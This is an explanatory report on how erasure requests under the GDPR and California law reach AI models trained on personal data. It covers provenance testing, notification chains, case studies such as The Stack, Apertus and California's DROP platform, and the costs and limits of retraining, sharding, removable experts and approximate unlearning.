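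Testers can get stronger evidence if they can open the model files. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how closely they match, then makes three other comparisons. A compressed copy of the model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original, where 1 is a perfect match, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 real models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 that had one, and raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) also found a wide gap between related and unrelated models. Three known derivatives of Llama 2 scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336, while seven independent models with the same architecture all scored below 0.00005.

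Even a high similarity score can be disputed. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight patterns in a Huawei model and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the figure for days until somebody showed that unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

A positive result may not mean much for the patient. The vendor started from an open base model that many other developers also use, and Stemma's benchmark counts any two models from the same base as related. A match between the hospitals' model and the vendor's might therefore show only that both started from the same base. A tester with access to the files could subtract the base model's weights from both and compare what remains, since Bin Adil and Aamir report that separate fine-tuning runs change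 the weights in nearly unrelated directions.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers another way to tell the branches apart, using the order in which a developer fed data to its model. Developers shuffle their data before training, so an independent model's outputs should have no relation to that order. The tester measures how strongly the suspect's outputs correlate with the real order, then repeats the calculation for many random orders, which gives an exact limit on the rate of false alarms. If the vendor tested for the order in which it fine-tuned on the letters, a match would point to the vendor's model rather than the shared base. The vendor could run this test only if it had kept the letters and a record of their order.

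Distillation is even harder to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir say comparing weights can't detect it, because the student's weights don't come from the teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* counts distilled students as unrelated to their teachers when scoring its method.

Outputs may not reveal it either. *TokenPrint* (2026) examined five student models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled from its large R1 model, starting from Qwen and Llama weights. Out of 33 candidates, the test ranked the documented starting model first for one student and second for the other four, each time behind a close relative. The test couldn't clearly separate the students from other Chinese developers' models by their resemblance to DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1 (p = 0.13). That comparison included only 13 models, so it is weak evidence that distillation leaves no trace. Still, a test on the hospitals'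 model would be more likely to identify the software firm's starting weights than the vendor's model.

All of these tests also require someone to already suspect a particular model. Using Stemma to screen the 2.94 million models that Erfan and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would produce about 29,000 false alarms at a 1% error rate, and would miss every private model. Showing that a model descends from one trained on the patient's letter also doesn't prove that the letter is still in the model. Testing for that requires membership inference.

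### Models in the dark

The derivatives that Graßhoff and colleagues call "models in the dark" are hidden from both the original developer and the person whose data was used, so a deletion request can arrive anywhere in the chain. If the patient writes to a hospital because its software produced her name, the source is several companies upstream. A request to the clinic would have to reach copies several companies downstream.

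Data can also pass from a model back into training. Graßhoff and colleagues note that companies sometimes reuse a model's inputs and outputs for training. If the student model drafts a letter containing the patient's details and a hospital later supplies its letters to another vendor, her data enters a new chain with no link to the clinic.

The Hugging Face figures cover only public models. Horwitz and colleagues point out that companies and laboratories hold many more in private repositories. Only the base model in the clinic's chain is public, so an outsider would not find the rest online. The private part is easier to trace in one way, because a company that licenses a model has a contract with its customer, whereas a developer who posts a model for anyone to download may not know who took it.

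The patient can trace those business relationships by using her right of access. CNIL says a company that can identify her in its data must tell her who received the data and what it knows about the source. If it finds her data in a model, it should also tell her who received the model and, if it didn't design the model itself, where the model came from. She could learn of the vendor from the clinic, the software firm from the vendor, and the hospitals from the firm. At one month per answer, this takes three months, or nine if each company claims the full extension. Her search may well stop at the firm, which has none of her letters and can say it is unable to identify her.

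### What disclosure laws add

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market before that date, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In its template for the summary, the European Commission asks companies to name the large public datasets they used and to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

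This could help the patient find out whether the base model's maker scraped a large site that mentions her, but it probably wouldn't reveal anything about the letters. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model generally takes on these duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 100,000 letters would take far less, so the summary would cover only the base model.

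Since 1 January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI for public use to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes personal information. Fine-tuning that materially changes a system also triggers the duty, so the law can apply further down the supply chain, to a company like the vendor. But it covers only systems for members of the public, which it defines to exclude a hospital's medical staff, so a tool that only hospital doctors use would not be covered.

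Another California law, SB 361, covers data brokers, companies that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. Brokers have to register with the state every year, and since January 2026 they have had to disclose in their registration whether they sold consumers' data to a developer of generative AI, or shared it with one, in the past year. They don't have to name the developer. A person can use the register to decide which brokers to question, but can't learn from it whether her own data was sold or shared.

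### Keeping records and keeping less data

Tracing data well requires detailed records, but the GDPR requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. For example, a clinic's register of which patients' letters went into which model is also a list of its patients, and somebody could leak or steal it.

CNIL lets companies discard identifying data they no longer need, and it doesn't require those that scrape the web to keep the address of every page. But they do have to document their sources well enough to respect people's rights and show that they comply with the law. In CNIL's medical example, a developer that reuses a dataset to build an AI for analysing scans has to record where the dataset came from and, where possible, how to contact the organisation responsible for it.

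By that standard, the vendor would have to be able to name the clinic but not necessarily find the patient's letter. The standard is reasonable for billions of web pages, where an index of everyone mentioned would itself be a privacy problem. It is less reasonable for 100,000 letters from one clinic, because the vendor could easily keep a useful index and the data is far more sensitive.

The vendor could also delete the letters and keep only an index listing the clinic's reference number for each letter, the training runs that used it and its place in the training order. The clinic has to keep the originals for some years, so it could look up the patient's reference numbers and send them to the vendor. The index would still count as personal data, because the clinic can connect the numbers to people, but a thief who took it would learn no names or diagnoses. If the vendor later suspected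 that another company had copied its model, the clinic's letters and the vendor's index would be enough to run the test that requires both the letters and their order.

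## Passing the request to vendors and other recipients

Telling recipients of the patient's letters about her request is a separate job from working out who they are. The legal rules for telling them depend on whether the clinic knows their identities.

### Two duties to inform

Article 19 of the GDPR covers recipients that a controller gave the data to, while Article 17(2) covers data that the controller made public, in which case the controller may not know who copied it.

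| | Article 19 | Article 17(2) |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The controller has erased, corrected or restricted the data | The controller made the data public and now has to erase it |
| Whom to tell | Each recipient | Other controllers that are using the data |
| What to tell them | What the controller has done | That the person wants them to erase their links and copies |
| How much effort | All of them, unless that is impossible or disproportionate | Reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost |

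Under Article 19, the controller also has to name the recipients if the person asks.

Both duties are only to inform. A recipient that is itself a controller, as the vendor is for its training, decides independently whether the patient has a ground for erasure.

Article 19 applies only to erasure that the controller has carried out, and the clinic can probably keep its original letters. If the clinic erases nothing, Article 19 doesn't require it to notify the vendor, even though her case against the vendor is much stronger. She would do better to write to the vendor herself.

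Sometimes a request also has to go back to whoever supplied the data. In the *Proximus* case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2022, a man asked the Belgian phone company Proximus to take him out of its directories. Proximus removed him, but published his details again after his own phone operator, Telenet, included them in a routine update. The court held that a regulator may require a company in Proximus's position to tell both its supplier and the other directory publishers it had supplied that he had withdrawn his consent, and to take reasonable steps to inform search engines. The same thing could happen to the patient if the vendor removes her letters and the clinic sends them again in next year's batch.

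### Hosted, licensed and published models

What a developer has to do about a model depends largely on how it supplied the model. Graßhoff and colleagues distinguish three cases.

In the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send it text to process. Only the developer has the weights, so it can replace the model once and every customer will use the corrected version from then on. This is the easiest case by far, but correcting the hosted model doesn't change any student model that a customer has already distilled from its outputs. The software firm could have collected enough outputs to do this even if the vendor had only hosted its model. If those outputs included the patient's details, the vendor would have disclosed her data to the firm, and Article 19 would cover that disclosure too.

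In the second case, the developer gives the model itself to particular customers, as the vendor did with the software firm and the firm did with the hospitals. Article 19 applies to any such model that contains personal data. CNIL also wants the developer to supply an updated version and, if necessary, to require customers by contract to use only a regularly updated version.

Network traffic, which worries Graßhoff and colleagues because modern models take up many gigabytes, is unlikely to be the main obstacle in the clinic's chain. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. Sending it to 40 hospitals would transfer 640 gigabytes, taking about 14 hours on an ordinary 100-megabit connection. Producing the update would probably cost more than sending it, because the vendor has to repeat its fine-tuning before the firm can repeat its distillation, and the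 hospitals would presumably want to test the new model before doctors rely on it.

An update can also expose the person it is supposed to protect. Graßhoff and colleagues point to attacks that compare a model before and after unlearning, some of which recovered the deleted data. A customer that installs the new version and keeps the old one can make this comparison. Contracts should therefore require customers to delete the old version. CNIL only suggests that developers encourage them to do so.

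In the third case, the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, and Article 17(2) applies. Graßhoff and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to inform everyone, and give the example of Meta's Llama models, which people have downloaded more than a billion times. They suggest that published models could include an update mechanism, as ordinary software does. But someone who has the weights can run them offline or switch off the updates, and the developer can do little to stop them.

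### Logs, interfaces and contracts

CNIL recommends several measures that make the second and third cases easier to manage, but a company has to set them up before it shares anything.

If a publisher requires people to sign in to download a dataset or model, and logs the downloads, it can later write to everyone who took it. For the riskiest data, CNIL prefers application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one organisation's software communicates with another's. If the vendor fetched letters from the clinic through an API whenever it needed them, and kept no copies, the clinic could withdraw a letter from use by deleting it in one place. The vendor's model would retain whatever it had already learned from the letter.

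CNIL also recommends telling recipients about the different versions of a dataset, and using the licence to require anyone who reuses the data to pass on the effects of deletions, corrections and objections. Developers can publish a notice of each update so that a person who made a request can see whether it has taken effect.

A contract can close the gap in Article 19. The clinic could require the vendor to act on every request the clinic forwards, whether or not the clinic erases its own copy. But a contract generally binds only the companies that signed it. To get the patient's request to the hospitals, the clinic's contract would have to require the vendor to include the same terms in its licence to the software firm, and to require the firm to include them in its contracts with the hospitals. If the vendor leaves them out, the clinic can take action against the vendor but probably has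 no claim against the software firm or the hospitals.

### The Stack

The Stack is a large public dataset of source code for training models that write software. BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, built the first two versions from public code on GitHub and lets programmers ask for their code to be removed. Many of the issues involve copyright and consent rather than privacy, but the removal process is similar to the one CNIL recommends.

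Anyone who wants The Stack's files must share an email address and accept the terms in BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*. They agree to replace their copy with the most recent usable version, and BigCode promises to email them when that version changes. Anyone who shares a copy must make the new users accept the same terms.

This only works if BigCode keeps publishing new versions. BigCode's *Datasets* describes a plan to publish one every three months, and to stop distributing the dataset in its current form if BigCode could no longer maintain it. The last listed version of the original Stack leaves out code whose owners had asked for its removal by 9 February 2023. A deduplicated edition of it was still available in July 2026 and had 20,100 downloads in the previous month. Someone who had followed the terms exactly could therefore have code whose owners had asked for its removal more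 than three years earlier.

It is harder to tell whether users follow the terms. The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice, reports 50,200 downloads of the dataset by May 2023. BigCode can email those users, but the terms don't require them to confirm that they have replaced anything. There is clearly demand for removal, since Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* lists 1,664 entries in BigCode's main opt-out queue. It also reports that entries across all of BigCode's projects take about two months to close on average.

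The terms also leave out models trained on the dataset. A user asked in the kiyono thread *Queries for the latest usable version* whether existing models have to be retrained when a new version comes out. The thread contains no answer.

BigCode's lookup tool showed another programmer that their code was gone from version 2.1 of the dataset (arborelia, in *Legal issue(s)*). But according to the programmer's complaint, Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, and BigCode had trained its own model, StarCoder2, on that version. This isn't necessarily a breach, because the terms require people to update their copy of the dataset and don't mention models. It does mean a programmer can complete the whole removal process and still have their code in a model from the same project. The only reply came from a user who was training models on the dataset and promised to leave the programmer's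 code out, which nobody else in the thread could have verified.

Other companies have used the dataset too. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* names Nvidia and JetBrains among those that trained models on earlier versions.

The newer versions have weaker terms. BigCode's *Terms of Use for The Stack v2* keep the duty to update but drop the clause on passing the terms to new users. Hugging Face released a third version in 2026 and removes code from it before each patch release. But Hugging Face's documentation for the full collection, *The Stack v3*, doesn't mention a duty to update, and the licence it names mainly requires users to credit the source. A copy of the training edition has since appeared under another account, with Hugging Face's documentation attached. If Hugging Face removes a programmer's code from the original, the code will stay in that copy unless the copy's owner removes it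 too.

### Apertus

Apertus is an open language model that the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. Anyone can download it, and its developers can't replace the copies already in use, so they send out an output filter instead of a new model.

Under the acceptable use policy for Apertus, people can send deletion requests to the model's developers, who will regularly publish a file of hashes reflecting those requests. Anyone running the model can install the file as a filter that removes the personal data from its outputs. The developers "strongly advise" users to download the latest file every six months. They had not yet published one when the model launched.

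A filter file is much smaller than a model, and installing it requires no retraining. The file contains codes instead of names, but someone could hash a list of common names, look for matches in the file, and learn who had asked for deletion. CNIL recognises this kind of risk and advises companies to use general rules that stop a model from producing any personal data, and to use a list of individuals only if such rules won't work. A company that uses a list should keep it secure and check whether the filter's effect on outputs makes it easier to work out who is on it.

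A hash filter could also miss a misspelled name, or a description that identifies the patient without naming her. It works only where someone has installed it. The policy makes each user responsible as a controller for the personal data they process, but it only recommends the filter. Users don't have to report whether they have installed it, so the developers can't know how many copies of Apertus apply a given request. If a company distilled a student model from Apertus, it would have to add the filter to that model separately.

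### California's deletion platform

California's Delete Act of 2023 created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). A resident files one request with the state, and every registered data broker has to retrieve it.

Residents have been able to file requests since 1 January 2026, and brokers have had to process them since 1 August. A broker must check the platform at least once every 45 days. It receives lists of hashed identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. It hashes the identifiers in its own records the same way and looks for matches. It then deletes the matching people's data, tells its service providers and contractors to do the same, and reports the outcome of each request to the platform. It must also keep deleting new data it acquires about them, which deals with the problem in the *Proximus* case.

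Unlike BigCode or the developers of Apertus, California can penalise companies that ignore a request. The fine is $200 per request for each day of delay, so a broker that left 1,000 requests unanswered for a month could owe $6 million. But independent audits don't begin until 2028, so until then evidence of compliance will come mostly from brokers' own reports and from investigations.

A DROP request covers data brokers but not companies that have already bought the data, such as AI developers, and the Delete Act doesn't require brokers to inform those companies. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business that receives an ordinary deletion request must also notify third parties it sold the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A Californian whose data went from a broker into a model may therefore need to make both kinds of request, though the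 ordinary request applies only to data that the business collected from her.

### How well ordinary deletion works

All of these mechanisms assume that a company can delete its own data when someone asks. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reviews how well companies and public bodies do this. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 replied. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", and a few rated it high.

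Most of the problems were basic. Seventeen authorities found controllers whose procedures for handling requests were missing, incomplete or out of date. Some controllers treated closing a user's account as erasure while keeping the data in their internal systems. One thought emails were exempt. Others claimed to anonymise data instead of deleting it, but only masked part of it.

Half of the authorities had concerns about backups. Many controllers had no specific way to apply a deletion request to a backup and waited for the system to overwrite it. If a vendor deletes the patient's letters but later restores them from a backup, it could train on them again.

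Most of the controllers had little practice because they had received no deletion requests in the previous two years. Bulgaria's chapter of the EDPB's *National Reports on the CEF Right to erasure* (2026) reports that 20 of its 23 respondents used no technical tools to process requests, and about 43% skipped the questions on handling particular cases because they had never received a request. The Bulgarian authority still rated compliance as high. At the other extreme, one respondent had software that deleted a user's data immediately and generated a record as proof.

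The situation is probably worse than the survey indicates. In most countries that ran it as a fact-finding exercise, at least 60% of controllers replied, but in four that contacted very large numbers of controllers, only 0.6% to 14% did. The EDPB suggests that some did not reply because they had no procedure or feared an investigation.

The authorities also asked how controllers inform recipients about a deletion, but none of the seven problems in the main report concerns this. The review therefore gives a baseline for whether companies can delete their own data, but not for how often they tell recipients about a deletion.

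### How many recipients a request would miss

Without real figures, it is still possible to work out how quickly small failures add up. Suppose each company passes a request to the next one 90% of the time. The chance that it gets to the end of a chain is

chance of completing the chain = 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of links. For the three links from the clinic to one hospital, this gives 73%. For a chain of five links, it gives 59%.

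Most suppliers have more than one customer. Suppose the first company has three recipients, each of those has three more, and each of those has another three. That makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 recipients. A company on the third level gets the request only if all three links above it work, so the expected number that miss it is

missed = 3 × (1 − 0.9) + 9 × (1 − 0.9²) + 27 × (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 0.3 + 1.7 + 7.3 = 9.3

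Nearly 80% of the missed recipients are on the last level, where the hospitals are. The request reaches everyone only if all 39 links work. If each link has a 90% chance of working, the chance of that is 0.9³⁹, or 1.6%.

| Chance that each link works | Five-link chain completed | Expected number missed, of 39 | Chance that all 39 are reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 9.3 | 1.6% |
| 95% | 77% | 4.9 | 14% |
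| 99% | 95% | 1.0 | 68% |

The 90% figure is an illustration, not a survey result. The model also assumes that every company knows all its recipients, that each recipient has only one supplier, and that links fail independently. The first assumption is optimistic, given how little companies tend to know about their chains. The second may be pessimistic, since a company with two suppliers has two chances to hear about a request.

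The assumption that links fail independently is probably wrong, because a company with no procedure is likely to tell none of its recipients. If each company tells either all three of its recipients or none of them, the expected number missed is still 9.3. But only 13 companies now have to pass the request on for it to reach everyone, so the chance of that rises to about 25%.

If recipients had to confirm each request, a company could see which ones hadn't answered and try again. If a second attempt also works 90% of the time, independently of the first, the success rate for each link rises to 99%, and the expected number missed falls from nine to one.

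With a central list like California's, no company has to depend on another further up the chain to pass on the request. If all 39 companies had to check the list themselves, and each did so 90% of the time, about four would miss the request instead of nine. The chance of reaching all 39 would still be only 1.6%. Whoever runs the list also has to know which companies to include, which is easier for registered brokers than for companies that downloaded the data anonymously.

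These figures count a company as reached once it receives the request, even if it does nothing. If each company that receives the request deletes the data 90% of the time, the number still holding the data in the original 90% case rises from about nine to about twelve.

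## Removing a person's data from one model

A company that holds a model and receives a valid deletion request can retrain the model without the person's data, adjust the existing weights, or leave the weights alone and filter the outputs. If it planned for deletion before training, it may have to retrain or remove only one part of the model.

### Retraining from scratch

To retrain, the developer deletes the person's records from the dataset and trains a new model on the rest. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. The new model will therefore differ from the old one by more than the effect of the deleted records. To allow for this randomness, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, say a method has unlearned a record if it produces each possible model with the same probability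 as training without that record would. Retraining meets this definition if the developer found every copy of the record.

Retraining the largest models to remove a person's data would be very expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train Grok 4, at a cost of about $490 million. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on vague public statements from xAI. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though newer models may have cost more. A company with 100,000 H100s would need about 102 days to repeat the run, which is longer than the GDPR's maximum of three months.

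Retraining a model at least doesn't require repeating the research behind it. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other work that a developer can skip when it already knows how to build the model. Even so, repeating those final runs every quarter would have cost about $2 billion a year.

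The transcription vendor's bill would be tiny. Denain and Wu convert computing work into chip time with a formula that also works for fine-tuning:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

If the vendor's model has 8 billion weights and the vendor trains it three times on 100,000 letters averaging 500 tokens each, it trains on 150 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, or 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and achieves a quarter of that would finish in about eight hours. At $2 an hour, the vendor would pay $16. With the ranges that Denain and Wu use for efficiency and price, the cost would be between about $9 and $40. Testing the new model before hospitals rely on it would cost far more.

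Researchers developed most of the alternatives to avoid the cost of retraining. A vendor that can repeat its fine-tuning for $16 has little reason to use them, unless it no longer has the letters.

### Retraining once for many requests

A developer whose model is expensive to retrain can spread the cost by collecting requests and retraining once for all of them, as CNIL allows. A $490 million run costs $490,000 per request if it covers 1,000 requests, and $49,000 if it covers 10,000. Until the model is retrained, it contains the data of everyone waiting.

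*AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report by Shrishak that the EDPB commissioned, describes a policy that combines differential privacy with periodic retraining. The company deletes the stored records when it receives each request, but retrains the model only once enough requests have built up. Differential privacy could make the wait for retraining less risky.

Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee as the number of deletion requests grows. In its basic form, it has a setting, ε, and one record can make any particular outcome of training at most e^ε times as likely. For k records together, the limit is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1, and 20 records can change it by a factor of at most about 7.4.

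Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy still isn't unlearning, because each record's influence on the model is small but not zero. Setting ε, the limit on that influence, to zero would remove it, but then the model couldn't learn anything from the data.

### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a way to retrain only part of a system. They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

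1. Split the data at random into shards, with each record in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate part-model on each shard. The part-models never exchange updates, so a record can affect only the one trained on its shard.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a query, give it to every part-model and combine the results, for example by majority vote.
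5. To delete a record, find its shard and slice, load the copy saved before that slice, and continue training from there without the record.

With 20 shards, a single deletion request requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves less, making retraining a shard at most 1.5 times as fast on average.

The savings shrink when a company handles several requests together. If requests fall on shards at random, the chance that one request misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of shards. The chance that all k requests miss it is (1 − 1/S)ᵏ. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

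shards to retrain = S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

| Requests in the batch | Shards to retrain, of 20 | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding saves time only when the number of deletion requests is less than three times the number of shards. A patient whose three letters are in three different shards counts as three requests, so the vendor should keep each patient's letters in one shard.

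The company could also put data from the people most likely to ask for deletion in the same few shards. This would reduce retraining, but Bourtoule and colleagues warn that it could make the model less fair, for instance if those people belong to a group that the model already disadvantages.

The experiments used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Unlearning 8 records from a dataset of shopping histories was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and unlearning 18 records from a dataset of house-number photos was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

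ImageNet, a dataset of about 1.3 million photos in 1,000 categories, was much harder. With 39 requests, the method was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of photos for which the right category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each part-model had seen too few photos of each category.

The guarantee also requires that people's requests don't depend on the models the company has published, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. The patient may well break this condition by writing to the company after seeing her name in a draft. If most requests come from people whose part-model memorised them, the records left in each shard are no longer a random selection, and which records remain can reveal information about the deleted ones. The paper obtains a guarantee that covers such requests by drawing each shard independently,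 so a record can be in more than one.

### Why sharding suits language models poorly

Large language models benefit from training on a lot of varied text, but sharding gives each part-model only a fraction of it. The ImageNet result suggests that this could severely reduce performance. The developer would also have to run all 20 part-models for every token of every answer, which could easily take more computation than the retraining it avoids. Copies of the same web page may be in several shards, so deleting it could mean retraining several part-models. A popular chatbot could receive 60 deletion requests in a day, and at that rate sharding would save almost no retraining.

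Sharding works better for fine-tuning. Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on public images and split only the further training into 10 shards. Accuracy fell by about four percentage points. The vendor could shard its letters in the same way, but it would gain little because each run costs only $16.

Saved copies of the model can help even without shards. Developers typically train a large language model on most of its data only once, so they can return to the last copy saved before the model reached the person's record and continue training without it. If the record's position is random, this avoids repeating half of the run on average. With k requests, developers have to return to a copy saved before the earliest of the records, and the average share they avoid repeating is 1/(k + 1) of the run, which is 10% for nine requests and 1% for 99.

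### Removable modules

Newer designs divide the model by data owner. They build on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks which experts process each token.

In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), every data owner starts from the same public model. The owner freezes that model's weights, adds a new expert beside the public one, and trains only the new expert and its entry in the router. A developer then combines everyone's experts into one model, without seeing their data. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and router entry. No other weights depend on the data, so the removal is exact and requires no retraining.

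This depends on skipping an optional last step. To improve the router, the developer can tune all its entries together on public texts that resemble each owner's private data. A classifier trained on the private data picks those texts, so the remaining entries could carry a faint influence from an owner who later leaves. A developer that wants an exact guarantee would have to repeat the tuning without the texts picked for that owner.

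Separating the data lowers performance, but less than one might expect. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, compared with 36.9 for the public model alone and 51.5 for a conventional mixture of experts trained on all the data together, using about twice the computing. The full version has 37 billion weights and combines public data with seven datasets that stand in for private ones. When Shi and colleagues removed its news expert, it became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little.

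A module can still leak data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents from the maths dataset, and counted a document as extracted if any of 10 attempts nearly reproduced the text that followed. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a standalone model trained on the maths data and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with the maths expert. It was 0.1% for a public model not trained on the data, because some openings have only one likely continuation. Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy for owners with sensitive data.

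A removable module suits an owner who withdraws a whole dataset. If the clinic had its own expert module, deleting that module would remove all 100,000 letters. To remove only one patient's letters, someone would have to retrain the clinic's module without them, though the other owners' modules could stay as they are.

The guarantee also depends on keeping the shared layers free of private data. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a design that averages the layers outside the experts, so deleting one expert leaves its contribution in the average. The paper recommends keeping the full average only if the user doesn't need perfect unlearning. Otherwise, the developer can recalculate the average from the remaining experts.

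All these designs require planning before training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead restructures an existing model, moving knowledge of a chosen subject into removable experts. But the method still uses a light round of conventional unlearning after the removal, and it targets a subject rather than one person's records.

### Adjusting the existing weights

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished model and changes its weights to counteract what it learned from the data. Most methods raise the model's error on the data to forget while keeping its error low on other data. The simplest way to write this is

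minimise: −(error on the data to forget) + λ × (error on the data to keep)

The number λ sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the rest of the model. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) lists this method, GradDiff, among the standard ones.

In the patient's case, the vendor would repeatedly take a few of her letters and a few from other patients. It would calculate which changes to the weights make her letters less likely and the others more likely, then shift the weights slightly in that direction. This takes far fewer steps than training a large model, and the vendor needs only a sample of the other patients' letters. If the vendor has already deleted her letters, the clinic could supply them again.

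It is hard to know when to stop training a model to forget a person's data. A language model's error on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gives the correct token. If the model gives a patient's surname a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.7. At one in a thousand it is 6.9, and at one in a million it is 13.8. The error has no upper limit, so the term in the training objective that rewards a higher error keeps rewarding further changes, which can damage the rest of the model.

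The right target is the error of a model that had never been trained on her letters, not the highest possible error. Such a model would give her surname about the same probability as any other unfamiliar name. If the company's model gives it a probability a thousand times lower, someone testing the model could guess that the company had tried to remove her data.

Unlearning can fail in another way in mixture-of-experts models. According to *GRIP* (2026), it can train the router to send the relevant text to different experts while the original experts retain the information. The model then appears to have forgotten the information, but someone with access to its internals can recover it by forcing the model to use the original experts. *GRIP* restricts changes to the router so that unlearning has to alter the experts themselves.

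### Hidden or removed

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning removes information from a model or only stops the model from using it. They took an image classifier already trained on a large general collection of images and fine-tuned it on two sets of photos, each with 10 categories. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one category from each set, birds in one and gas pumps in the other.

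Next, Jang and colleagues tried to restore the lost category. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to find features specific to birds. As the unlearned model processed a photo of a bird, they measured how those features differed from the original model's and shifted them in the original's direction by ten times the difference. The remaining layers then finished processing the photo. If the model recognised the bird again, they concluded that the unlearning had only suppressed the information.

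By this test, most of the methods had hidden the category. For both birds and gas pumps, 8 of the 12 returned to more than 80% accuracy on the forgotten category when the researchers intervened in at least one of the three tested layers. AdvNegGrad, which raises the error on the forgotten data while preserving the rest, went from recognising no birds to recognising all of them. SalUn, which changes only the weights that seem most relevant, went from 0% to 96.3%. The exception was EU-K, which resets and retrains some layers, and stayed at 0% throughout.

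For retraining, one of the eight, Jang and colleagues returned to the classifier as it was before fine-tuning and retrained it without the bird photos. Its accuracy on birds was 0%, but restoration raised this to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. They attribute the recovery to the original training, which had already taught the network features useful for recognising birds.

That result limits what the test can show about a deletion request. The retrained model had never used the deleted photos, so its high score can't have come from memorizing them. It still had general information about what birds look like, and the strong push from the original model's features may also have raised its score. For the patient, the equivalent would be a model that still has information about her disease in general. The study is good evidence that a model can stop giving an answer without losing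 the information behind it, but weaker evidence that one person's record survives unlearning, because Jang and colleagues tested only the removal of whole categories from image classifiers.

### Lost accuracy and repeated requests

Approximate unlearning can make the whole model worse. Graßhoff and colleagues report that unlearned models typically perform worse than retrained ones, and that the damage can grow exponentially as a company removes more data. They say it is unclear how far a company can refuse a deletion request because unlearning would ruin its model. The EU's AI Act complicates this by requiring high-risk systems to maintain appropriate accuracy.

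Deletion may also damage the model more for some groups than for others. Shrishak notes that some groups are more likely to ask for deletion, and that minority groups have fewer records to begin with. If several patients with a rare disease ask for deletion, the model may get worse at writing letters about that disease for other patients. A company should check accuracy for each group as well as overall.

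Requests also keep arriving. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-Based Regularization*, made image generators unlearn 50 pictures one after another. They measured how closely each generator could still reconstruct the deleted pictures, and how good its other images were, using a standard score on which lower is better. The results for a generator of celebrity faces show the trade-off:

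| Method | Similarity to the deleted pictures | Image quality score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining pictures only | 0.860 | 20 |
| NegGrad, which raises the error on the deleted pictures | 0.113 | 441 |
| ReTrack, which steers the generator towards similar pictures | 0.411 | 31 |
| Jeong and colleagues' method | 0.397 | 26 |

NegGrad scored best on whether the deleted pictures were gone, but it wrecked the generator. Jeong and colleagues also found that later deletions could partly undo earlier ones. The similarity between the generator's images and the first deleted picture fell, then sometimes rose again as the researchers deleted more pictures.

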